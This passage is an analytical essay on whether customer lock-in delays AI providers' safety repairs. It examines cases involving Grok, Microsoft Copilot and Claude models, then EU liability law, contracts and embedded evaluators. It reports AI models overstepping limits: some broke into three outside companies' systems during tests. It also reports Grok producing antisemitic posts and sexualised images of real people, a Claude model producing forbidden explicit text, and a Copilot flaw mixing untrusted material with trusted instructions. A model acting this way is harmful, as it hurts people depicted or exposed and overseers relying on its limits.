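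xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, acted within a day in July 2025. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought back some old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* describes the result. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it noticed the problem the next morning. It paused Grok's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, then removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

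xAI tested the instructions piece by piece. It blamed lines that told Grok not to worry about giving offence and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok had posted its replies in public under xAI's own brand, and the embarrassment is enough to explain the speed whether or not any customer would have left.

Pausing the replies took a few hours, but a lasting repair was harder. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on 12 July that several hours of work on the instructions had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next underlying model to be much better. His explanation doesn't quite match xAI's statement, which blamed the update, but the update may have brought out tendencies that the model already had, and changing those meant training a new model.

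### Grok's image tools

xAI was slower six months later, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. One incident involving two young girls dates from 28 December 2025, and xAI had still not commented when Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) appeared on 2 January. At the peak that month, users asked Grok to undress people thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

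| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 9 January | xAI limits Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, but leaves them free in the separate Grok app |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | X says it has stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
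| 14–16 January | Reuters reporters test the Grok chatbot, which produces sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts |
| 26 January | The European Commission announces an investigation |
| 27–28 January | The reporters test again and get images in 29 of 43 attempts |
| 3 February | The UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation |
| 14 October | Ofcom says it will now decide whether X met its legal duties |

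The dates suggest that regulators had some influence. The first restriction came on the day of the deadline set by Ofcom (2026), and the wider one came two days after the formal investigation began. But public condemnation was growing at the same time, and its influence can't be separated from the regulators' by dates alone.

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that xAI's first restriction left Grok's image tools available to paying users. The reason was not necessarily commercial, since payment can make abuse easier to trace. But subscribers kept the feature for another five days, until xAI imposed the block reported in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

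Even then, the repair covered mainly what Grok posted in public. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the Reuters investigation, reports that the nine reporters used clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They often told Grok that the person had not consented or was especially vulnerable. Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualized images in large numbers, but the chatbot still made them on request. The share of attempts that produced such images fell from 82 to 67 per cent between the two rounds, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the rounds.

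The reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. So technical difficulty is probably not the only reason Grok kept complying.

Lock-in does not explain it well either, since most Grok users could easily have tried another chatbot. Those who wanted these images had a reason to stay because the other three chatbots would not make them, so xAI might have lost some users if it had fully fixed the problem. The people in the pictures often had no dealings with xAI, so they could not put pressure on it by leaving. Making it easier for customers to switch would not have solved this problem of harm to outsiders, which was described earlier.

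Grok's public posts also brought more legal pressure on X than its private chats brought on xAI. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the regulator could investigate the spread of illegal images on X but not their creation by the standalone Grok service.

X made further changes under pressure over the following months. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom found some users could reach pornography on X without verifying their age, and that X then changed its systems to block it. X also met targets it had agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspected illegal content faster. Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law.

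### Repairs to Microsoft's Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. Its business customers probably find it harder to leave than ChatGPT's users do. A company can stop using Copilot and keep its email with Microsoft, but a rival assistant would need access to the same messages and files. Leaving Microsoft altogether would mean moving all those messages and files.

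In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot that could have exposed a business's confidential data, and reported it privately. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft had finished the fix by 11 June, when Aim made the flaw public. This was about five months after the discovery, somewhat longer than the 96 to 119 days typical of the Zero Day Initiative's cases.

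Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, also considered five months unusually long. Gruss said it was a new kind of flaw, and that finding the right teams at Microsoft and teaching them about it took time. AI agents handle trusted instructions and untrusted material together, and Gruss thought a permanent solution would need a redesign. Aim sells protection against such flaws, so it had some incentive to stress how new this one was. Still, the failed first attempt is good evidence that the repair was technically hard.

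Aim chose to wait for a complete fix before publishing the flaw, so Microsoft did not face a fixed deadline like Project Zero's 90 days. Customers could not threaten to leave over the flaw because they did not know about it. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything.

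Customers first reported another Copilot failure on 21 January 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Businesses can label emails as confidential and set a rule that keeps Copilot Chat from using them, but a coding error let it summarise labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft gave the cause in a notice dated 3 February.

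Those complaints led Microsoft to start releasing a fix in early February, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. Microsoft's notice drew little attention until the technology press reported it, according to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. About four weeks after the first complaints, Microsoft told customers that the fix was working and reaching the last affected systems. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes a company statement that the update had gone to business customers worldwide.

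So customers who would have found it hard to leave got a repair started before the failure made the news. They had noticed the failure because it broke a rule they had set up to protect their own secrets, and lock-in does not weaken that reason for monitoring. We can't tell from one case whether Microsoft would have taken less than four weeks if those customers could have left easily.

### Claude models sold through an API

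Deployers that build on a model through an API depend on the provider in a different way, because the model's failures appear in their own products. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced explicit content in response to all ten direct requests, although Anthropic's rules forbid it. A researcher got the model to go further over a longer conversation and reported this through Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, but received only automated replies.

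Ten requests is a small sample, but it is enough to show that the safeguard was weak. A model that complied with three-quarters of such requests would comply with all ten in only about one of every 18 tests.

Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model, but it handled about 1.17 million API requests on one day in August 2026. Deployers could also buy it through Microsoft and Amazon. Dubach's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists it as still available on 7 November, with 5 February 2027 as its earliest retirement date.

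The case looks much like the neglect that aftermarket theory predicts. The flaw was in an older model that existing products still used, while Anthropic was steering new customers towards later models. Anthropic could have added a filter without waiting for deployers to upgrade, which would have been much simpler than redesigning Copilot.

There are other possible explanations. Explicit text is a less serious failure than a leak of company secrets, and Anthropic may have had more urgent work. A filter might also have blocked legitimate requests, such as questions about sexual health. Scott's brief summarises other people's reporting and includes neither the date of the researcher's report nor a response from Anthropic, so it can't establish how long Anthropic knew about the problem or why it left the model on sale. The model's presence on a price list in November doesn't prove that the flaw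 remained, because Anthropic could have added a filter by then.

Anthropic responded much faster to complaints about a new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it backed down the next day. Hardly anyone could have built a product on the model by then, so competitors could still win nearly all of its future business.

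Here the provider backed away from a restriction rather than fixing a safety problem. This suggests that API customers can get a provider's attention quickly, but may use their influence to make a model less restricted. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch, so bad publicity may have been especially unwelcome, though there is no direct evidence that investors played a part.

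OpenAI cut off the maker of the talking bear Kumma, but that did not help any other deployer whose product had the same weakness.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Kumma and the limits on Fable 5 because neither case involved a repair to a model or to the software around it. The entries in the column on leaving are judgements based on the type of product, because none of the sources measured switching costs.

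| Case | When the provider learned of it | Who made it public | What changed, and when | Could customers leave? | Pressure on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | By 27 April | Users and press | New instructions on 27 April, rollback by 29 April | Easily | Users and press |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | 8 July | Grok itself, by posting on X | Replies paused on 8 July, old code removed by 12 July | Easily | Users and press |
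| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | By 5 January at the latest | Users and press | Partial limits on 9 and 14 January | Easily, but many victims were not customers | Press and regulators |
| Copilot data flaw, 2025 | Early in the year | The researchers, after the repair | First attempt in April, complete by 11 June | With difficulty | A private report, with publication to follow |
| Copilot and confidential emails, 2026 | 21 January | Technology press, in February | Fix began in early February and took about two weeks to reach most customers | With difficulty | Customers, then press |
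| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Not reported | Press | No fix reported | Depends on the deployer | A researcher and press |

In the table, providers whose customers could leave easily changed something within days, while Copilot's customers waited weeks or months. Lock-in could explain this difference, but so could the type of fix available. Most of the quick responses were ones a company can make at once, such as restoring an older version or switching a feature off. As far as published accounts show, Microsoft had no earlier version of Copilot without the 2025 flaw to restore.

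Comparing Copilot's two failures is more informative, because the product and its customers were much the same. Microsoft began releasing a fix for the email error about two weeks after the first complaints, but took about three months to attempt a repair of the earlier flaw. Lock-in can't explain the difference. The email error was an ordinary coding mistake that customers had noticed, while the earlier flaw was new to Microsoft and known to only a few people.

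Similarly, in January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's public account earlier and more thoroughly than its private chatbot, although users could have replaced either with a rival's image tool. Differences in visibility and legal exposure fit that pattern better than differences in switching costs.

These comparisons show how much other causes can matter, but they do not rule out an effect of lock-in. If its customers had been ready to leave, Microsoft might have assigned more engineers to the 2025 flaw and repaired it sooner, even though the repair would have been just as difficult.

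None of the cases contains direct evidence that lock-in delayed a fix. Such evidence might be an internal message proposing to postpone a repair because the affected customers would stay anyway, or a ranking of repairs by the revenue at risk. Gruss gave the only detailed published explanation for a long delay, blaming the novelty of the flaw and the time needed to involve the right people. The Opus 4.6 case would be more useful if Anthropic explained what it did with the researcher's report.

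There is equally little evidence that staff or investors pressed for a repair. OpenAI's expert testers raised doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release, but the company overrode them, and it did not mention a staff protest in its account of the rollback.

### What publicity did

Publicity came before the restrictions on Grok's images and probably contributed to them, but it did not get every failure fixed. When Reuters repeated its test of the Grok chatbot after asking xAI for comment, the chatbot still produced sexualised images in two-thirds of attempts. xAI responded to the reporters' questions only by accusing the media of lying.

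In both Copilot cases, Microsoft began its repair before the failure became widely known. The researchers who found the 2025 flaw intended to publish, and expecting that publicity may have encouraged Microsoft to finish the repair, as studies of ordinary software suggest. With the email error, Microsoft apparently started the repair because of complaints alone.

CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing* argues more harshly that providers take basic precautions only after someone exposes the harm. Its main example is from July 2026, when Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three outside companies during tests. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic already had the logs but reviewed them only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The article discloses that its author has proposed a technical standard for monitoring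 AI traffic, which is a reason for some caution. The email error is also a counterexample, since Microsoft began repairing it before the press took an interest.

The Anthropic example shows that news about one provider can lead another to look for the same problem. Aim hoped for this when it published its findings about Copilot, because other companies' agents might have similar flaws. Such publicity works even if no customer leaves, and it can reach providers not named in the original report. A deployer that does not disclose a failure, in order to protect its reputation, therefore also deprives other companies of a warning.

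However, the press is more likely to cover failures that are easy to describe and illustrate, such as a chatbot praising Hitler or generating fake nude images of a celebrity. A chatbot that wrongly rejects 3 per cent of insurance claims may do a great deal of harm without producing a single answer that a newspaper would report. A provider that responded mainly to press attention would repair the first kind of failure sooner, even if its customers were equally free to leave over both.

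### Failures that stay private

Some failures become known only because the provider chooses to reveal them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gap lasted 11 months and that Anthropic revised its February assessment as a result. The gap affected contractors' conversations, not a product on sale, but a provider could also miss a gap in the filters around one deployer's fine-tuned model, and the deployer might never find out.

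Failures in AI products for businesses are probably more likely to stay private than those in consumer products. Anyone can test a public chatbot, but only a bank's staff and suppliers can examine its internal assistant. Even when a provider informs its customers, the public may not find out, as almost happened with Microsoft's notice about the emails. Microsoft now also publishes notices of some cloud flaws after repairing them. Its *CVE-2026-42824*, on another Copilot flaw, states that the repair is complete and that customers need not act. Customers benefit from learning about such flaws, but by then they can no longer influence the decision to fix them.

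If publicity gets failures fixed whether or not customers are locked in, a list of public cases could hide a large effect of lock-in on private ones. Suppose there are 100 failures among customers who can leave and 100 among customers who are locked in, and ten in each group become public. Providers fix nine of the ten public failures in each group within a month. They fix 60 per cent of the private failures if customers can leave and 30 per cent if they can't.

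| | Customers can leave | Customers are locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Public failures fixed within a month | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Private failures fixed within a month | 54 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| All failures fixed within a month | 63 of 100 | 36 of 100 |

A researcher who saw only the public cases would conclude that lock-in made no difference. The numbers are invented, but we would expect this pattern from Burnat and Davidson's model.

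Public cases can also make providers look slower than they are, because outsiders have more time to find a failure the longer it goes unrepaired. If an outsider has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a failure on any given day, a failure repaired in five days has about a 5 per cent chance of becoming public before the repair, and one repaired in 100 days has a 63 per cent chance. Any list compiled from news reports would then over-represent slow repairs, and it would also over-represent locked-in customers if lock-in caused some of the delays.

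Incident databases can also date failures too late for measuring repair time. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) is dated 18 February 2026, four weeks after customers first complained and about two weeks after Microsoft began to release the fix. A researcher who measured repair time from that date would find that Microsoft had started the repair before the incident. The error would be small for Grok's posts of July 2025, which were public from the start. It would be largest for failures that customers first reported privately, many of which would be in the business products that are hardest to leave.

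## Laws, contracts and outside evaluators: pressure that does not depend on leaving

Lock-in does not reduce the fines or damages a provider may have to pay, and the provider may still have to answer to a regulator or explain itself after an evaluator publishes a finding. Other rules, such as a right to switch, work by making it easier for customers to leave, so they would achieve nothing if no customer ever changed provider.

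### The right to switch

The EU's main law on switching is the Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*. Its sixth chapter covers "data processing services", which are mostly cloud services, and has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Pinsent Masons' *The New Switching Regime*. A customer can start a switch at any time, and the provider can require no more than two months' notice. The old provider then has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if 30 days is not technically feasible, according to the law firm Linklaters' briefing *EU – The "Data Act"*. Loyens & Loeff, another law firm, adds that the customer gets at least 30 more days to download its data. Providers may currently charge only their direct costs for a switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches.

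These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 (marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission*, 2025). For contracts dated 12 September 2025 or earlier, the amendments would loosen the switching rules for many services adapted to one customer and for many smaller providers. EU governments agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the Parliament's largest group had interrupted its negotiations. The 2023 text remains in force until the three institutions agree.

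The Data Act does not mention access to AI models, but its definition of a data processing service seems to cover hosted ones. The definition, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, is on-demand network access to a shared pool of "scalable and elastic computing resources" that a customer can obtain with little effort. Deployers of a hosted model send requests to shared computers and pay for what they use. Bird & Bird reads the definition broadly enough to include new kinds of "as a service" products. A provider could object that it sells a model's answers rather than computing resources, and Pinsent Masons expects the answer to depend on each service's functions. A deployer that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines isn't buying such a service from the model's developer.

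### Prompts and fine-tuned models

If the Data Act does cover model access, a deployer can take its "exportable data", meaning the inputs and outputs that its use of the service generates. The definition excludes anything protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. Loyens & Loeff describe a related exemption for data about the internal workings of the provider's service. The following table applies these rules to the items a deployer would want to move. The middle column gives interpretations, because the law does not name these items.

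| What the deployer wants to move | Does the right to export cover it? | Is it useful with another provider's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts stored with the provider | Probably | Yes, after rewording and testing |
| Records of past requests and answers | Probably | Yes, as material for tests |
| Examples used for fine-tuning | Yes, if the deployer supplied them | Yes, for training a replacement |
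| The fine-tuned weights | Probably not | No, because they work only with the original model |
| Embeddings | Probably | No, because other models can't read them |

Many deployers already keep copies of their prompts and training examples, so the right to export them saves little when they switch providers. The fine-tuned weights would be the most expensive item to replace, and the provider can probably refuse to hand them over.

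The Data Act contains a stronger duty, to help a customer achieve *functional equivalence*, meaning broadly comparable results from the new service. But Article 30, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, limits this duty to basic infrastructure such as servers and networks. For other services, providers must offer open interfaces and let customers export data in a machine-readable format. A deployer can therefore demand its archive of conversations, but not that a rival's model answer in the same way.

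In the earlier example, switching would cost the deployer $600,000, including $90,000 for contracts and security approval. Even if the Data Act removed that $90,000, the remaining $510,000 would exceed the $450,000 the deployer would gain over three years, so the deployer would stay. The Act is more useful to a deployer that faces a large exit fee. It may not remove every such fee, because it limits charges for the switch itself but does not clearly forbid a charge for ending a fixed-term contract early.

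In Computer Weekly's *EU Data Act comes into force amid fears of regulation fatigue*, Brenton O'Callaghan, chief product officer of the software company Avantra, warned that the Act "won't necessarily make it easier or quicker" to change cloud provider. He said that the large cloud companies attach detailed conditions to their switching offers. If moving stored files remains hard, moving a product tuned to one model's behavior will be harder still. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* quotes the Act's description of switching, which covers ending one contract, signing another and moving data. None of these steps involves checking whether a new model is safe for the deployer's users.

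### Liability for a missing safety update

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, puts pressure on companies even if no customer leaves. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the EU market after that date.

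A maker can normally avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a lack of software updates needed to keep the product safe and supplying them was within the maker's control. Providers control the weights of a closed model and the computers it runs on, so they may find it hard to argue that a repair was beyond their control. The company must pay compensation if someone is hurt because an update was missing, but the directive does not itself order anyone to release one.

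In a case like the talking bear, an injured child's family could sue the toymaker. They might also be able to sue the model's provider, because the directive covers makers of defective components and counts some digital services as components. Neither company could escape liability to the child by contract, though they could agree between themselves who would bear the cost. Courts can also order companies to hand over relevant evidence, so the family could obtain records that a locked-in deployer had no reason to look for. If a company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective.

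The directive excludes much of the harm AI models can cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A deployer can't use it to recover refunds it paid to unhappy customers, and if a chatbot wrongly rejects a person's insurance claim, that person can't use it to recover the loss. Both would need another route under national law, if one exists.

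It may also leave pinned versions under the older rules if they were on the market before 9 December 2026 and their providers have not substantially modified them since. Providers could therefore face the weakest liability for the old models they have least commercial reason to repair. A new toy containing an old model might still come under the new rules, but courts have yet to decide such cases.

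A provider that has released a corrected model can argue that the deployer chose not to use it. The directive's introductory text allows a similar excuse when the owner of a product fails to install an update. The deployer would then bear more of the responsibility and might decide to upgrade sooner. The deployer described earlier preferred to wait six months because upgrading at once would cost $100,000 and save only $75,000. It would upgrade immediately if it also expected the old model to bring more than $25,000 in injury claims over those six months.

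### Duties to monitor, report and correct

Regulators can act before anyone sues. The next table compares the product liability rules with the laws that regulators enforce.

| Law | Who must act | Duty closest to a safety fix | When it applies | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, software and components | Compensate people hurt by a defect, including one that an update would have removed | To products reaching the market after 9 December 2026 | Damages |
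| AI Act, rules for the most powerful general models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Mainly the company that sells the system | Monitor it in use, correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules, and report serious incidents | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, usually whichever is higher |
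| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected devices and software sold in the EU | Repair security flaws during the product's support period | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Up to 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, usually whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |

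The EU's AI Act comes closest to letting a regulator order a repair. If a powerful general model poses a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can require its provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power does not depend on how many customers would leave. But it is aimed at large-scale dangers, so it may never cover a chatbot that gives poor advice in one company's app. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

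The duties for high-risk systems cover more ordinary harm, for example from software used in hiring or credit scoring. The company that sells the system must collect evidence about how it performs in use and normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. That company is often a deployer that built its system on somebody else's model. It may be able to withdraw its product but not retrain the model inside it, so it needs the provider's help to meet its duties.

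These duties will also apply later than first planned. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that governments gave final approval to amendments in June 2026, and KIberblick notes that the delays took effect in July. Even once the duties apply, regulators will depend on companies for much of their information. Burnat and Davidson point out that providers control many of the records a regulator would need, such as logs of attempts to provoke failures, and cite research that finds the EU's AI Office short of resources for the job.

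The Cyber Resilience Act is the most explicit about repairs. It requires makers to fix security flaws without delay and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. If attackers are already using a flaw, the maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of this. But the Act concerns only security, so it would cover a talking toy that let a stranger listen in, but probably not one that explained how to light matches. It also applies only to products and the remote services designed to run them, so a hosted model sold on its own will usually fall outside it.

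SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most heavily to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, around catastrophes, loss of control and stolen model weights, so Grok's sexualised images and the explicit text from Claude Opus 4.6 would not have qualified. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, but the state cannot enforce a repair deadline unless the framework contains one.

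The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose a provider with $10 billion in turnover could avoid a violation with a $900,000 fix. If the maximum penalty were $1 million, the fix would be cheaper than the expected fine only if the chance of paying the full amount exceeded 90 per cent. If the law allowed a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, or $300 million, any chance above 0.3 per cent would be enough. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real thresholds would be higher.

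### What provider contracts promise

A contract could require repairs that no law covers, but standard contracts do not. The 2025 business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud were similar on the relevant points. The last column applies these terms to the deployer that pays $1 million a year.

| Subject | Usual terms in 2025 | Effect on the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions | It can recover at most about $1 million, however large its loss |
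| Indemnity | The provider covers certain copyright and similar claims over the model's output | It gets no help if a user is injured by bad advice |
| Service credits | Partial refunds for outages, if the customer's plan includes them | A 10 per cent credit for one month is worth about $8,300 |
| Changes and withdrawal | The provider may change or retire models, usually with notice | It may have to move before it is ready |
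| Unsafe behaviour | No promise to repair it | It cannot demand a fix by any date |

A model can give dangerous answers all month without the deployer getting a refund, as long as it stays available. Liability, even though it is limited, gives the provider some reason to keep its promises, but the provider does not promise safe answers. By contrast, providers agreed to bear some of the cost of copyright claims, which suggests that they can accept responsibility for a model's output when enough customers insist.

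A large deployer can try to negotiate better terms, such as a higher limit on liability, notice of failures reported by other customers, or the right to test a replacement model before the provider retires the old one. The two sides could also agree on a set of test questions, an acceptable failure rate and a deadline for getting back below that rate, which would be more realistic than a promise that the model will never misbehave.

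The provider and deployer could also agree in advance that the provider will pay part of the cost of switching if it leaves a serious failure unrepaired. Suppose it must contribute $200,000 after 60 days. In the earlier example, this would cut the deployer's own switching cost from $600,000 to $400,000, less than the $450,000 it would gain by leaving. The deployer could then credibly threaten to leave, which lock-in had prevented, and the provider would risk losing $3 million in revenue as well as the $200,000.

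A deployer is best placed to negotiate contract terms on safety fixes before it builds anything, when it would lose almost nothing by choosing another provider. Three years later its position is weaker, and a small deployer paying the published price may have to accept the standard terms at any stage. No deployer has much reason to use its bargaining power to prevent harm that falls entirely on outsiders, unless the law makes it pay for that harm.

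### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Courts and contracts are of little use against a failure that nobody outside the provider knows about. Some providers have recently let independent evaluators into their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work on company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

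METR's first publications under this kind of access appeared on 5 November. Anthropic had told the public in August that risks from its models' ability to automate AI research were low. After seeing private evidence, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it disagreed with the company on an important point, because it thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

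METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing. Disclosing the removal is much better than silent deletion, but a customer deciding whether to trust a model could not check the missing evidence and would have to rely on METR's judgement.

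METR's access is less secure than its freedom to publish might suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also considered METR too small for the task and too close to the industry, and quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The later public disagreement over the threshold is some evidence of METR's independence, but it does not answer the point about authority, because METR could not have made Anthropic act on its view.

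METR's assessments were also about research and catastrophic risk, not failures in customers' products. The same was true of an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes that exercise, which dealt with AI agents used inside the companies.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic.

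Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will send staff to OpenAI for six weeks from early December to examine the company's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the staff will not have employee-level access and that OpenAI will decide on any request to see more. Transluce accepts no payment. It can publish results about released models, subject to redactions, but not about models that only OpenAI uses. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full results, so it might be able to press for a fix even when Transluce can't publish the reason.

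Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had postponed a repair because the affected customers could not leave, that would be direct evidence that lock-in delayed a fix, which none of the public cases provides, but readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

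Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

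Evaluators working inside a company have advantages over those testing a finished model. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on a company's procedures, including how it responds when a model behaves badly. An evaluator with access to complaint records and repair logs could measure how long the company took to fix each failure and whether locked-in customers waited longer. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use instead. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo also warns that such work may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

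### The White House pledge

The work of METR's team and OpenAI's assessors also fits a wider commitment. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Working with an auditor does not commit a company to making the repairs the auditor recommends.

An audit's usefulness also depends heavily on what the auditors may examine. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier research on audits in which the audited company had negotiated the scope, data and publication rights. The same risk applies here, because a company could do well in an audit of how it trains its newest model while leaving an old model unrepaired.

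The pledge may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's team would seem to satisfy it at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord.

### Tests that anyone can repeat

Unlike evaluators inside a company, outsiders can test a product already on sale without the company's permission, as PIRG did with the talking bear. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. If testers put the same questions to several providers' models and published the results, deployers could compare how often each model failed.

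Public tests can't cover a fine-tuned version that only one bank uses, and a deployer's own instructions and filters can make its product behave better or worse than the model does in a test. Providers may also learn to do well on a fixed set of questions without changing much else. If testers kept asking older models the same questions, they could show whether a provider's filter had made a pinned version safer. Tests of only the newest models would miss the versions used by the customers who are probably most locked in.
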